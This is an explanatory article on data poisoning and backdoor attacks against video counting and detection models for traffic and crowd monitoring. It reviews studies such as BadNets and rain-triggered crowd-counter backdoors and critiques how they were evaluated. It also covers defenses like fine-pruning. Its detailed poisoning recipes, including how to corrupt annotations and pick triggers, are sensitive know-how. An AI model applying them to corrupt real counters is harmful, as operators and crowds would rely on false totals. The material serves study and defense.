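# Data poisoning attacks on video analytics for surveillance, traffic and crowd monitoring

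## How video models learn to count and detect, and how training data can be corrupted

Video analytics is software that turns camera footage into counts, detections, tracks or alerts. Road agencies use it to count vehicles, venue operators to estimate crowd size, and security staff to flag people or objects where there should be none. Most current systems use neural networks, which learn from images that people have labelled with the right answers. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the images, their labels or both so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A poisoned model may miss objects, report objects that aren't there, or miscount. In the best-studied form of the attack, it makes these errors only under a condition the attacker chose in advance and performs normally otherwise.

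### From camera to controller

*Real-Time Traffic Density Estimation* (Appiah Boadu, 2026) describes a traffic system with typical parts. An object detector, here a network from the widely used YOLO family or a rival design, draws a box around each vehicle in a camera frame. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame and gives each vehicle a persistent ID, so that a car in view for ten seconds is counted only once when it crosses a line. A filter compares each box with a fixed map of the road surface and drops any vehicle with less than half of its box on the road. The system then summarizes the remaining vehicles in ten numbers per frame, including the vehicle count, the share of road surface covered, the mean speed and a congestion index. A second, smaller network uses the last ten rows of these numbers to forecast the next five.

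Routing software, signal controllers and congestion forecasts are designed to use the detector's counts, without access to the video. If the detector reports 4 vehicles when the frame shows 20, these systems cannot correct the error unless the junction has a second sensor. In a surveillance room, the output goes to a human operator, but the difficulty is similar because the operator has no reason to look at a screen if its alert never fires.

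Much of this system relies on other people's data. Appiah Boadu trained the detectors on 5,716 labelled frames from the public library of Roboflow, a platform for sharing image datasets, and started from weights trained on COCO, a large public image collection. The road map came from the same Roboflow labels, so false "road" annotations could distort the filter even if the detector were sound.

### Counting boxes

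Detectors followed by trackers now dominate traffic counting, according to *Data collection from highways* (Lopes, Lira and colleagues, 2026). The training label for a detector is a set of boxes, each with a class such as "car" or "person". The absence of a box also acts as a label, because it trains the network to treat that part of the image as background.

In use, the network proposes many boxes and gives each a confidence score. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the score in the original YOLO as the product of three terms: the probability that the box contains an object, the probability that the object, if there is one, belongs to the class in question, and the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. The network has to estimate the overlap because it has no true box to compare against in use. The software then discards every box that scores below a fixed threshold.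 A car with values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 scores about 0.65, so it is counted if the threshold is 0.5. To remove it from the count, an attacker only needs to push its score below the threshold, for example to 0.45.

Several boxes usually survive for the same object, and non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any other that overlaps it too much, then repeats this with the next-highest box that is left. It measures overlap as intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Someone has to set the overlap limit by hand. Some newer detectors skip this step, and *YOLO26* (2025) describes one that outputs no duplicates.

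Counting boxes can undercount crowds. When one person stands behind another, their boxes overlap heavily, and a rule that deletes duplicates may remove one of them.

### Counting with a density map

In 2010 Lempitsky and Zisserman, in *Learning To Count Objects in Images*, proposed a way round this: estimate how many objects there are without finding each one. An annotator puts a single dot on every object, which is less work than drawing boxes. Software then replaces each dot with a small Gaussian blur, a smooth bump scaled so that its values sum to 1. Adding the bumps gives a density map, a grid the size of the image whose total is the number of objects:

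z(p) = Σⱼ N(p; Pⱼ, σ²), and count = Σₚ z(p),

where p runs over the pixels, Pⱼ is the position of dot j, and σ sets the width of the blur. (A dot near the edge loses part of its bump outside the frame, so a person half out of the picture counts as a fraction. Lempitsky and Zisserman regard that as desirable.) In one of their microscope images a detector could not settle how many cells a crowded rectangle held. The density map gave 9.37, and the true number was 10.

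A strip of eight pixels can illustrate the arithmetic, with three heads at pixels 2, 5 and 6. The blur puts half of each head on its own pixel and a quarter on each neighbouring pixel.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three dots | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| Dot at pixel 6 deleted | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

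Deleting one annotation lowers the target count by exactly 1, even with a wider blur. This is also true of the common variant in which the blur's width depends on the distance to neighbouring heads. Removing a dot then changes the shape of the bumps around it, but each bump still sums to 1.

Training consists of showing the network an image, comparing its output map with the target map, and adjusting the weights to shrink the difference. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Crowd Counting*, write the usual objective as the squared error summed over pixels and averaged over the N training images:

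minimise (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖ẑᵢ − zᵢ‖²,

with ẑᵢ the predicted map and zᵢ the target. Now suppose the network gets the strip right and outputs the three-head map, while the label has lost its dot at pixel 6. The squared differences at pixels 5, 6 and 7 add up to 0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25² = 0.375. The network pays a penalty for a correct count, and the next adjustment pushes its output down around the missing head. Nothing in the procedure distinguishes a false label from a true one.

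Density maps still lead in dense scenes. *CrowdCue* (Farazi, Ciftler and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the dominant approach to crowd counting and reports that the best recent systems have an average error of about 48 people per image on ShanghaiTech A, a standard test collection. The images average about 500 people, so the error is about 10%. Farazi and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general image-and-text model, which had an average error of about 70 on the same collection. A specialist counter with roughly 9,000 times fewer parameters does about as well. Small networks trained only to count are therefore still a sensible choice, and each needs a source of labelled crowd images.

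### General degradation and backdoors

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. The share of examples affected is the poisoning rate, written γ. NIST distinguishes attacks that degrade a model's overall performance from attacks that target a few chosen inputs, and from backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour learned in training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger may be a sticker, a pattern laid over the whole image, an object or a condition of the scene.

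A simple calculation shows how degradation differs from a backdoor in a counting network. Suppose an attacker deletes 80% of the dots in a tenth of the training images (γ = 0.1). If those images look like all the others, the network minimises squared error by predicting the average of the two cases, which is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 of the true count. Every reading is then about 8% low, and a comparison with a few hand-counted frames can show it. If the same images, with the same dots deleted, also carry a trigger, the network can separate the two cases. Ideally for the attacker, it then outputs the full count on ordinary footage and a fifth of the true count when the trigger appears. The manipulation ratio, ρ, is the ratio of reported to true count, so here ρ is 0.2 with the trigger and 1 without it. Real networks only approximate these figures.

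As NIST points out, a backdoor attacker has to corrupt the training data and later also get the trigger into the model's input. For a fixed camera, that usually means getting the trigger into its field of view.

The historical example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which poisoned a road-sign detector. It used Faster R-CNN, a leading detector at the time, and 8,612 images of US traffic signs. Gu and colleagues copied training images, pasted a yellow square, a bomb or a flower about the size of a Post-it note at the foot of the sign, and relabelled the stop signs among them as speed-limit signs. A detector trained without the poisoned images averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean images. The detectors poisoned with the square, bomb and flower averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, and they labelled 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the stop signs bearing those pictures as speed-limit signs. Gu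 and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

That photograph shows one sign on one day, and *BadNets* assumes a strong attacker, a contractor who runs the whole training process and can change anything in it. The attack also sometimes reduced performance on clean images more than the averages suggest. With the bomb as trigger, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a buyer who checked each class separately might have noticed. Later work has mostly examined how little control an attacker needs.

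### Dirty and clean labels

Gu and colleagues falsified the annotations, which makes theirs a dirty-label attack. A person looking through the data may notice a stop sign labelled "speed limit". In a clean-label attack, the annotations look correct. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) explains why this is harder to carry out. If a correctly labelled image is easy to recognise from its natural content, the network tends not to learn the trigger. To get the network to learn it, the attacker has to change the pixels subtly so that the natural content is harder to learn from.

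An attacker can also corrupt a model by changing only the labels, without altering any images. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) changed 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They computed the new labels so that training on them would move the network's weights along nearly the same path as training on conventionally poisoned images. The resulting model classified 99.4% of images containing the trigger as the attacker's chosen class, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.8 percentage points.

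Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced the effect at a rate of 3%, with 99.7% success and a loss of about three points, when the trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole image. With a small patch as the trigger, they reached only 32.4%, against a published 99.9%. Their patch covered nine pixels in one corner, while Jha and colleagues had put a patch in each corner, which may partly explain the gap. These tests used thumbnail pictures with one label each, whereas a crowd image has hundreds of dots, so a separate experiment would be needed to show that the result holds for counting. Corrupted labels seem likely to be hard to spot in counting data too, since few reviewers would notice 480 dots on a crowd of 500, while a truck labelled "deer" is plainly wrong.

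### Attacks that leave training alone

An evasion attack alters the input to a finished model, for instance with a printed patch that makes a detector overlook the person wearing it. The attacker exploits a weakness left by normal training and does not tamper with the model's weights. A false-data attack sends false readings to a control system while it runs, without altering any model. For example, an attacker might change "20 vehicles" to "4" on the link between the roadside computer and the signal controller. A poisoned vehicle counter could send the controller the same wrong number, but retraining on clean data, which can fix a poisoned model, would not secure a compromised network link.

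Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, compare evasion and poisoning attacks by what the attacker needs. They report that evasion can require little more than a line of sight to the camera, while poisoning generally requires privileged access to the data or model pipeline. That access requirement applies more to a carmaker's closed pipeline than to a counting model trained on publicly downloaded data, which outsiders routinely supply.

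### Four points of entry

The most obvious way to corrupt training data is through the footage. Someone who sells video, or posts it where collectors will scrape it, controls the images. If the buyer labels them in-house, the attacker is limited to clean-label methods. If the footage comes with annotations, as public datasets normally do, the attacker controls both. Sun and colleagues assume this second situation in their attacks on crowd counters. Their attacker has access to a small part of the images and of the files that record head positions, but not to the training itself. NIST notes that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on.

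Annotation is often done under a separate contract. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace hand-labelled the more than 14 million images in ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled pictures. Jha and colleagues argue that a colluding group on such a platform could submit false labels without standing out, since honest workers also make many errors. An attacker at this stage must control some workers' accounts or the contractor's output, and cannot edit the images themselves. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes a simple attack that works within this limit. The attacker picks a feature that some of the images already contain and falsifies the labels of only those images, so the feature becomes the trigger.

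To attack through pre-trained weights, the attacker must control either the file that the victim downloads or the training that produced it. The victim's own data can then be clean. NIST classifies tampering with a model's parameters as "model poisoning", since the victim receives a corrupted model and never sees the corrupted data. Gu and colleagues tested this route by retraining the last layers of a backdoored US sign detector on clean Swedish signs. The resulting model scored 74.9% on clean images, slightly above the 72.7% of a comparison model with no backdoor. With the trigger present, it scored 61.6% against the comparison model's 70.2%, so the backdoor had survived retraining but was much weaker. Amplifying the neurons responsible for the backdoor twentyfold before release lowered accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but also lowered clean accuracy to 68.3%.

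The last route is through a partner's model updates. In federated learning, several organisations train one model by sending updates to a server while each keeps its own footage, so the server has no footage to inspect. The attacker must control one participant or its machine, and can then corrupt either the local data or the update itself. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, cite work in which a single malicious participant planted a backdoor in the shared model.

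Appiah Boadu's traffic system depends on three of these four, since its footage and labels came from a public library and its starting weights from COCO. Such dependence is ordinary, and Appiah Boadu reports no tampering with any of the three. A few counters avoid this exposure. Lopes and colleagues built one with no training set to poison. It subtracts the static background and counts whatever moves across an imaginary line, and it reached 91% accuracy in a field deployment.

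### What a test on clean footage measures

Before accepting a model, a buyer normally runs it on footage kept back from training. The result is its clean accuracy, the probability that the model f gives the right answer y on an ordinary input x. The attacker cares about another quantity, the attack success rate, which is the probability that f gives the attacker's answer once a trigger T has been added:

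clean accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y], attack success rate = Pr[f(T(x)) = attacker's answer].

If no test image contains the trigger, clean accuracy gives almost no information about the attack success rate. A model can score 90% on the first and anything from 0 to 100% on the second. If the trigger appears by chance in one test frame out of a thousand, the resulting error lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point and looks like any other mistake. For counting models, the equivalent measures are the average manipulation ratio on clean images and on triggered ones. For detectors, the clean measure is usually mean average precision, which summarises how well the predicted boxes match the true ones across confidence levels.

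Poisoning sometimes lowers clean accuracy slightly, as with the two- or three-point loss in the label-only attacks. A buyer whose only training set is the poisoned one cannot notice this loss, because they don't know what an unpoisoned model would have scored on the same task.

Testing is less likely to reveal poisoning if the test footage comes from the same supplier as the training footage. Appiah Boadu split the Roboflow frames 70/15/15 into training, validation and test sets, which is standard practice. If 5% of the frames had been poisoned and spread evenly across the sets, about 43 of the 858 test frames would have had false labels. A backdoored model's false answers on those frames would match the labels, so the test would count them as correct.

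Even a tester who knows the trigger needs a baseline, because clean models also make mistakes. Dey and Islam found that a network trained on entirely correct labels classified 6.1% of dog images with the trigger as cats, but only 0.1% of truck images with the trigger as deer. A 6% success rate would therefore be substantial evidence of poisoning in the truck-to-deer case but none in the dog-to-cat case.

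## Crowd and vehicle counters poisoned to report false totals

Most early research on backdoors studied image classifiers. In 2022 Sun and colleagues trained crowd counters to report a chosen fraction or multiple of the true total whenever a rain pattern covered the frame. They knew of no earlier backdoor attack on a crowd counter. Their attacker can alter some of the images and annotation files but not the training process.

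### Altering the images and the annotations

The attacker first lays a trigger picture over each chosen image. If x is the original image and y is the trigger picture, resized to fit, the poisoned image is

x' = (1 − λ)x + λy, with λ = 0.3.

Every pixel is then 70% original and 30% trigger. Suppose the trigger has white streaks on black, and brightness runs from 0 to 255. A head with a brightness of 60 becomes about 119 under a streak (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 255) and 42 between streaks. Sun and colleagues chose this mix so that the people stay visible. The overlay reduces the original picture's contrast by 30%, so a network could learn to react to the dimming as well as the streaks.

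The attacker then changes the annotations in a way that depends on the target ratio ρ. If ρ is below 1, the attacker deletes dots at random and keeps a share ρ of them. In an image with 100 heads and a ρ of 0.2, about 20 dots remain, and the training software builds the density map from them as usual.

For a target between 1 and 2, the attacker adds dots to the file. With 100 heads and a target of 1.5, the attacker adds 50. Each new dot goes within half the average distance from an existing head to its three nearest neighbours, so the extra density falls where there is already a crowd. Multiplying the whole map by ρ also worked in this range, but did not hit the target accurately enough.

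For targets of 2 and above, Sun and colleagues multiply the finished density map by ρ, so that each head's bump sums to 2 or 3 instead of 1. This seems to need more access than the other two methods, because an annotation file lists only positions, and one position can't be made to count as three people. The attacker would have to change the density maps themselves, which might be possible if, for instance, the dataset includes them.

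The published formula for deleting heads reverses its two probabilities. It sets a head to zero with probability ρ and keeps it with probability 1 − ρ, so a target of 0.2 would remove only a fifth of the crowd and leave a ratio of 0.8. But Sun and colleagues also write that ρ = 1 means no attack and ρ = 0 means complete erasure, and their poisoned models produce ratios near 0.2. Both facts fit only if ρ is the share of heads the attacker keeps.

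### Why the trigger has to cover the frame

A three-by-three-pixel square, or even a single pixel, can work as a trigger for an image classifier. Sun and colleagues tried five-by-five-pixel patches on CSRNet, a well-known density-map counter from 2018, with 20% of the training images poisoned, but the patches hardly changed the predicted maps.

A mark in one corner can decide a classifier's output because the classifier gives one answer for the whole image, whereas a density-map counter gives a value for every location and relies mostly on nearby pixels. To report a fifth of a crowd, the counter has to lower its output at heads all over the frame, but a patch in the corner provides little information about a head on the far side. During training, the deleted dots therefore look like random omissions. Two similar groups of people, both far from any patch, may have full labels in one image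 and almost none in another, and the network averages the two cases. If a fifth of the images have lost 80% of their dots, it reports 0.84 of the true count with or without the patch.

A rain pattern puts some of the trigger next to every head. To measure the effect of size, Sun and colleagues blended in a snow pattern at 200 × 200, 400 × 400 and 500 × 500 pixels, and over the full image. Larger patterns brought the count closer to the target. Rain and snow also worked better than a pattern of light. They attribute this to the many scattered points in rain and snow, which interfere with the heads.

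Patches may face a similar limit in evasion attacks. *Towards Adversarial Patch Analysis and Certified Defense against Crowd Counting* (2021) presented a patch attack on density-map counters that were already trained. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations with Cross-paradigm Transferability on Localized Crowd Counting*, Anisha, Wang and Chellappan (2026) tested a later patch attack called PAP on one counter, and the average error rose only from 28.1 to 32.7 people per image.

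Even a frame-wide trigger does not work without false labels. As a control, Sun and colleagues added rain to 10% of the training images and left the dot annotations unchanged. With rain on the test images, CSRNet's count was 1.05 times the true count on ShanghaiTech B, and the counts from the other four models in the study were between 0.94 and 1.00 times the true count. This is to be expected, because training with correct labels penalises the network for any counting error the rain causes, so it learns to count people in spite of the rain.

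### Results on five models and four datasets

The five models were CSRNet, CAN, Bayesian Crowd Counting, SFANet and KDMG. Sun and colleagues attacked all five on ShanghaiTech B, a set of 716 street scenes, and attacked CSRNet on three more datasets: the denser ShanghaiTech A, 167 frames from Venice, and TRANCOS, which has 1,244 images of road traffic. The table shows CSRNet's results for the rain attack with a target of 0.2. Every ratio except those in the last column is for test images with the rain overlay.

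| Dataset | Average objects per image | No poisoning | 10% rain, true labels | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned | Ratio without rain, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech A | 501 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.03 |
| ShanghaiTech B | 124 | 1.25 | 1.05 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Venice | 212 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| TRANCOS | 38 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.94 |

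These are plain ratios of reported count to true count, the only reading that fits both the text and the tables of Sun and colleagues. Their published formula for the triggered ratio instead divides the reported count by ρ times the true count. A perfect attack would then score 1, yet they call an attack effective when the score is close to ρ. Under that formula, the 0.24 for ShanghaiTech B would mean a reported total of less than 5% of the crowd, and the 2.54 they list for a target of 3 would mean more than seven times the crowd.

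On ShanghaiTech B, a poisoned counter would report about 30 people for a typical crowd of 124 when the trigger is present, and about 122 when it isn't. On TRANCOS, it would report about 15 of 38 vehicles with the trigger and 36 without it. Altering 20 of ShanghaiTech B's 400 training images, a poisoning rate of 5%, was enough to hide two-thirds of the people.

The other models mostly behaved like CSRNet. With 10% poisoning on ShanghaiTech B, the result was 0.29 for both CAN and KDMG, and 0.16, below the target, for Bayesian Crowd Counting. Bayesian Crowd Counting learns from the dots directly, without first converting them to a density map, so the attack does not depend on how that conversion is done.

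SFANet is the exception. Its triggered ratio was 0.44 with 5% poisoning, 0.59 with 10%, 0.41 with 15% and 0.34 with 20%. There is no obvious reason for 10% poisoning to work worse than 5%, so the difference is probably chance variation between training runs. The tables give one figure per setting and no range over repeated runs, so differences of a few hundredths are weak evidence.

Sun and colleagues describe ShanghaiTech A as notably harder to attack than the other datasets, and infer that dense and varied scenes have some natural robustness. Their figures don't support this when the datasets are compared at the same target. At a target of 0.2, the hardest dataset to attack was TRANCOS, whose images have the fewest objects. At a target of 2, CSRNet reached 1.84 on ShanghaiTech A, which is closer to the target than it came on ShanghaiTech B (1.77) or Venice (1.72).

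### Extreme targets

They also conclude that extreme targets are harder to reach than mild ones. With 10% poisoning on ShanghaiTech B, CSRNet produced 1.13 for a target of 1.2, 1.38 for 1.5, 1.77 for 2 and 2.54 for 3. The gap between target and result grows from 0.07 to 0.46, but an attacker probably cares more about how much of the intended change takes place. That share was 65%, 76%, 77% and 77%, so the extreme targets did no worse.

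Undercounting was easier to induce than overcounting. With a target ratio of 0.2, the attack achieved 0.24, which is 95% of the intended reduction. Sun and colleagues suggest that sparse maps are easier for networks to learn than dense ones, in which the objects overlap heavily.

The lowest targets were tested only on ShanghaiTech A. A target of 0.05 of the true count gave 0.19 with 5% poisoning, 0.14 with 10% and 0.10 with 20%. For a crowd of 500, an attacker with 10% poisoning who wanted a reading of 25 would get about 70. That is nearly three times the target, but it still leaves 430 people uncounted. An attacker can also correct for the error by aiming lower. With 10% poisoning, a target of 0.2 gave 0.29, while a target of 0.1 gave 0.19.

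### Side effects on ordinary footage

Some of these backdoors would be noticeable. On Venice, poisoning lowered CSRNet's ratio without rain from 0.91 to 0.84. It raised SFANet's from 0.99 to 1.17 when the target was 2, and to 1.23 when the target was 3. A buyer who compared the model's counts with a few dozen hand-counted frames ought to notice a 23% overcount, but might attribute it to a mediocre model.

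A clean ratio near 1 also does not guarantee that a counter performs normally, because the ratio is averaged over images and overcounts can offset undercounts. If a counter reports 15 people where there are 10, and 500 where there are 1,000, the two ratios average 1. The poisoned CSRNet with a clean ratio of 1.03 on ShanghaiTech A was wrong by an average of 92 people per image. Some of that error would occur without poisoning, but the ratio does not show how much.

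### What the rain does without any poisoning

The table's column for unpoisoned models shows that the rain overlay alone causes counting errors, and whether a model overcounts or undercounts depends on the model and the data. CSRNet overcounted by a quarter on ShanghaiTech B and undercounted by about a fifth on ShanghaiTech A and Venice. The other four models, all tested on ShanghaiTech B, undercounted, with ratios between 0.78 and 0.97.

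This makes little difference for the large undercounts, because a ratio of 0.24 is far below anything that rain alone produced. But it matters a great deal for the overcounts on ShanghaiTech B. The attack with a target of 1.2 produced a ratio of 1.13, which is less than the 1.25 from an unpoisoned model in the same rain. The attack with a target of 1.5 produced 1.38, only 0.13 more than the unpoisoned model. A better comparison is the model that was also trained on rainy images, but with true labels. Its ratio was 1.05, so the false labels account for a rise of about 0.08 with the target of 1.2 and 0.33 with the target of 1.5. The attack with a target of 1.5 therefore works, but the one with a target of 1.2 has a small effect that could be partly noise.

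The same control is also useful to honest developers. On ShanghaiTech B, adding correctly labelled rainy images made all five models' counts in rain more accurate. SFANet, for example, improved from 0.78 to 0.97.

Real rain and snow also degrade camera images. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of sensors for railway crossings, lists fluctuating brightness, changes in contrast and hidden objects among their effects. An operator who notices that counts are 20% off on a wet day could blame the weather. This might help an attacker who wants only a small error, but weather would hardly explain a count that missed three-quarters of a crowd.

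### A newer counter

Sun and colleagues attacked models from 2022 or earlier. In *Vulnerability and Defense* (2025), Luo poisoned both CSRNet and the newer CLIP-EBC, which builds on CLIP, a pre-trained image-and-text model. CLIP-EBC treats counting as classification, sorting counts into ranges instead of predicting them directly.

Luo used a Hello Kitty picture as the trigger, stretching it over the whole frame and blending it in at λ = 0.1, a third of the strength used for the rain. Luo added 40 poisoned images to the 400 training images of ShanghaiTech B. The picture does not resemble a field of scattered points, so covering the frame may matter more than the texture of the pattern.

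Luo altered the labels in four ways and counted an attack as successful when the total was wrong by more than 10% in the intended direction.

| Change to the annotations | Success on CSRNet | Success on CLIP-EBC |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 100 heads (keep one if there are fewer than 100) | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| Halve the heads | 93.7% | 59.8% |
| Double the heads | 86.7% | 99.1% |
| Add 100 heads | 21.2% | 37.0% |

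The figures for doubling are uncertain because Luo gives two for each model, 86.7% and 54.4% for CSRNet and 99.1% and 91.1% for CLIP-EBC. The higher figures are probably right, because a breakdown of the same results by error size adds up to 88.6% for CSRNet and 99.1% for CLIP-EBC.

The criterion for success is easy to meet. When Luo halved the heads, CLIP-EBC reported between 70% and 90% of the true count on 54% of the triggered images, and less than 70% on only about 6%. By comparison, the rain attack with a target of 0.5 brought CSRNet's average ratio to 0.47 on the same dataset. The fainter trigger is a likely reason for the difference, though the two studies also trained their models differently.

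There is also no test of the unpoisoned models on images with the trigger. Even on ordinary images, the unpoisoned CSRNet was wrong by more than 10% about a third of the time. The 21% success rate for adding 100 heads to CSRNet's counts may therefore be no more than normal error.

Placement may explain why doubling the heads worked but adding 100 failed. To double the count, Luo put each extra dot one pixel away from an existing head, so the network only had to strengthen a response it already gave. Sun and colleagues also placed their extra heads beside real ones. The 100 added heads seem to have been placed at random, where the image may have had no features for the network to associate with them. Neither study compares the two placements with the number of added heads held equal, so this explanation remains a guess.

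Poisoning harmed the older model much more. The share of ordinary images that CSRNet counted to within 10% fell from 68% to between 41% and 50%, which Luo describes as not much of a decrease but which a buyer with an unpoisoned model for comparison would surely notice. CLIP-EBC started at 77% and ended between 68% and 82%, depending on the change to the labels. With two of the four changes it became slightly more accurate on ordinary images, so a clean test would give no warning at all. (Retraining on clean images later weakened most of the attacks on both models.)

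### Why not just replace the video?

In all these experiments, software added the trigger to the test images. To do the same with a working camera, an attacker would have to alter the live video before it reached the counter. Anyone with that access could replace the video, for instance with a recording of the same square on a quiet day, or change the total after the model produces it, so poisoning the training data months in advance looks like wasted effort.

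*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) makes a general form of this objection to research on evasion attacks, which is that a motivated attacker might prefer a method with no machine learning in it. One of its examples is a number plate designed to fool the software behind a traffic camera. The driver gains little from it, because a person can review the photograph and read the plate. Mud or a spray that hides the plate from both people and software is a better choice. Replacing the video has the same advantage over backdooring the counter, because an operator who checks the screen sees an empty square that matches the low count rather than a full one that contradicts it.

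The objection is stronger because an attacker can also cause miscounts by altering the video, without any poisoning. Anisha and colleagues trained a network to add a faint pattern to each frame that makes already trained counters miss people. They tested it on seven recent models, some of which produce density maps and others head positions. The average error rose about sevenfold, and the attacker did not need to know which model was in use. A pattern trained against the counter HMoDE raised the error of another counter, P2PNet, from 46 to 421 people per image on ShanghaiTech A. In the weakest pairing, the error still rose from 75 to 172.

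The pattern may have been easier to see than its stated limit suggests. Anisha and colleagues set a limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255 for any pixel, which would keep a standard measure of image quality above 30 decibels. But they report about 19 decibels, which corresponds to typical changes of about 28 levels. Their tests were digital too, and they leave physical tests to future work.

Poisoning gives an attacker more control over the count than the pattern from Anisha and colleagues, which only lowers counts, and by an amount that depends on the scene. In one series of tests, the counter missed 22% of the people in images with fewer than 100, and 58% in images with more than 1,000. With a backdoor, an attacker can aim for half or one and a half times the real count, so the false total still rises and falls with the real one. That might matter to an attacker who wants believable figures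 over several weeks, but poisoning isn't worth the trouble for a single wrong reading on one evening.

### Would real rain work?

Sun and colleagues answer the objection only briefly. They chose rain, snow and light as triggers because they believe natural effects make an attack stealthier and are easy to simulate in the real world. If real rain could activate the backdoor, the attacker would not need access to the video.

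They did not test real rain or report a test with a different rain picture. They resized the same picture to fit every training and test image, so the network may have learned that particular arrangement of streaks, or the loss of contrast that comes with it, rather than rain in general. Unlike the overlay, real rain changes from frame to frame and brings wet ground, reflections and umbrellas.

Experiments on other kinds of model give reasons for doubt. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, found that backdoors become far less effective when the trigger's appearance or location differs from that used in training. *Detector Collapse* (2024) attributes physical triggers' poor results on object detectors to their reliance on one fixed pattern.

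Some physical triggers do work. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) trained face recognition models on photographs of ten volunteers with seven real objects that people can wear or hold, and the resulting backdoors were effective. Digital poisoning can also be enough. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes an attack on a lane detector in which real traffic cones activated a backdoor planted with edited images. But it notes that reflections, another trigger that researchers add by image editing, still needed testing in real settings. A rain overlay is closer to a reflection than to a traffic cone, since it has no fixed shape and mixes with everything in view.

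*Detector Collapse* also suggests a way around the problem. When its attack used many slightly different pictures of a basketball in training, a real basketball kept activating the backdoor as the distance and viewing angle changed. An attacker could presumably do the same with many different pictures of rain. The objection stands against the published attack until somebody trains a counter that way and tests it on wet-weather footage.

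A trigger that responded to real rain would have its own drawbacks. The attacker would have to wait for rain at a useful time, and the backdoor would activate every time it rained, giving people more chances to notice a false total. A buyer could find it without special tools by hand-counting the people in a few dozen frames from a rainy afternoon and comparing the result with the counter's output. A counter that had learned the attack on ShanghaiTech B would report about a quarter of the people in those frames.

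## Removing a backdoor from a counting model

A buyer who discovers that a counter fails in the rain can replace it with a model trained on images known to be clean. The new model won't have the backdoor because it wasn't trained on the false labels. Repairing the old one makes sense only when retraining is impractical, for example when the buyer received the model without its training data and has only a few dozen labelled frames. Researchers designed most repair methods for image classifiers, and the few tests on counters have had mixed results.

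### Pruning, fine-tuning and fine-pruning

In a backdoored classifier, some neurons output almost nothing on ordinary images and become active only when the trigger appears. The simplest repair is to find and delete these neurons, which a defender can do without knowing the trigger. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) ran clean images through a network, recorded each neuron's average output, and deleted neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. They stopped when accuracy on clean images had dropped by more than 4%.

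They tried this on the last convolutional layer of three backdoored networks. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% for a face recogniser triggered by sunglasses, from 77% to 13% for a recogniser of spoken digits, and from 98% to 35% for a traffic-sign detector triggered by a Post-it note. These reductions required removing 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons, but most of those neurons had contributed little to accuracy on ordinary inputs.

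Liu and colleagues then showed how an attacker who controls training can defeat pruning. The attacker prunes the network first, trains the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and puts the deleted ones back as decoys. A defender who prunes this network removes the decoys first, then neurons that serve both the backdoor and the normal task. In the face recogniser, accuracy on clean images had fallen below 23% by the time the backdoor stopped working.

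Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the model on clean images, has a different weakness. Neurons that are dormant on clean images don't affect the output, so this training does little to change them. Fine-tuning alone only lowered the attack's success rate on the traffic-sign detector from 99% to 92%. Fine-pruning, which prunes first and then fine-tunes, lowered it to 29%. Against the version with decoys, fine-pruning lowered the rate from 90% to 37%.

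### Adversarial neuron pruning

*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) proposes removing sensitive neurons instead of dormant ones. The defender searches for small changes to the network's weights and biases that cause the largest errors on clean images. In a backdoored classifier, these changes tend to activate the backdoor without a trigger, which reveals the neurons responsible for it.

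The defender gives each neuron a mask value between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept), and looks for the set of values m that minimises

α L(m) + (1 − α) max L(m, δ, ξ).

L(m) is the error on clean images with the mask applied. The second term is the largest error an adversary could cause by changing the weights by δ and the biases by ξ, both within a small limit ε. The constant α balances the two terms. If a neuron makes the network fragile but contributes little to ordinary accuracy, its mask value drops towards 0 and the defender prunes it.

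### Pruning a poisoned CSRNet

Sun and colleagues tested all three pruning methods on one of their own models, a CSRNet trained on ShanghaiTech A. They had poisoned 10% of its training images so that it would report only a fifth of the crowd in the rain. For pruning and fine-pruning, they removed 90% of the neurons in four layers, the last two that extract image features and the last two that produce the density map.

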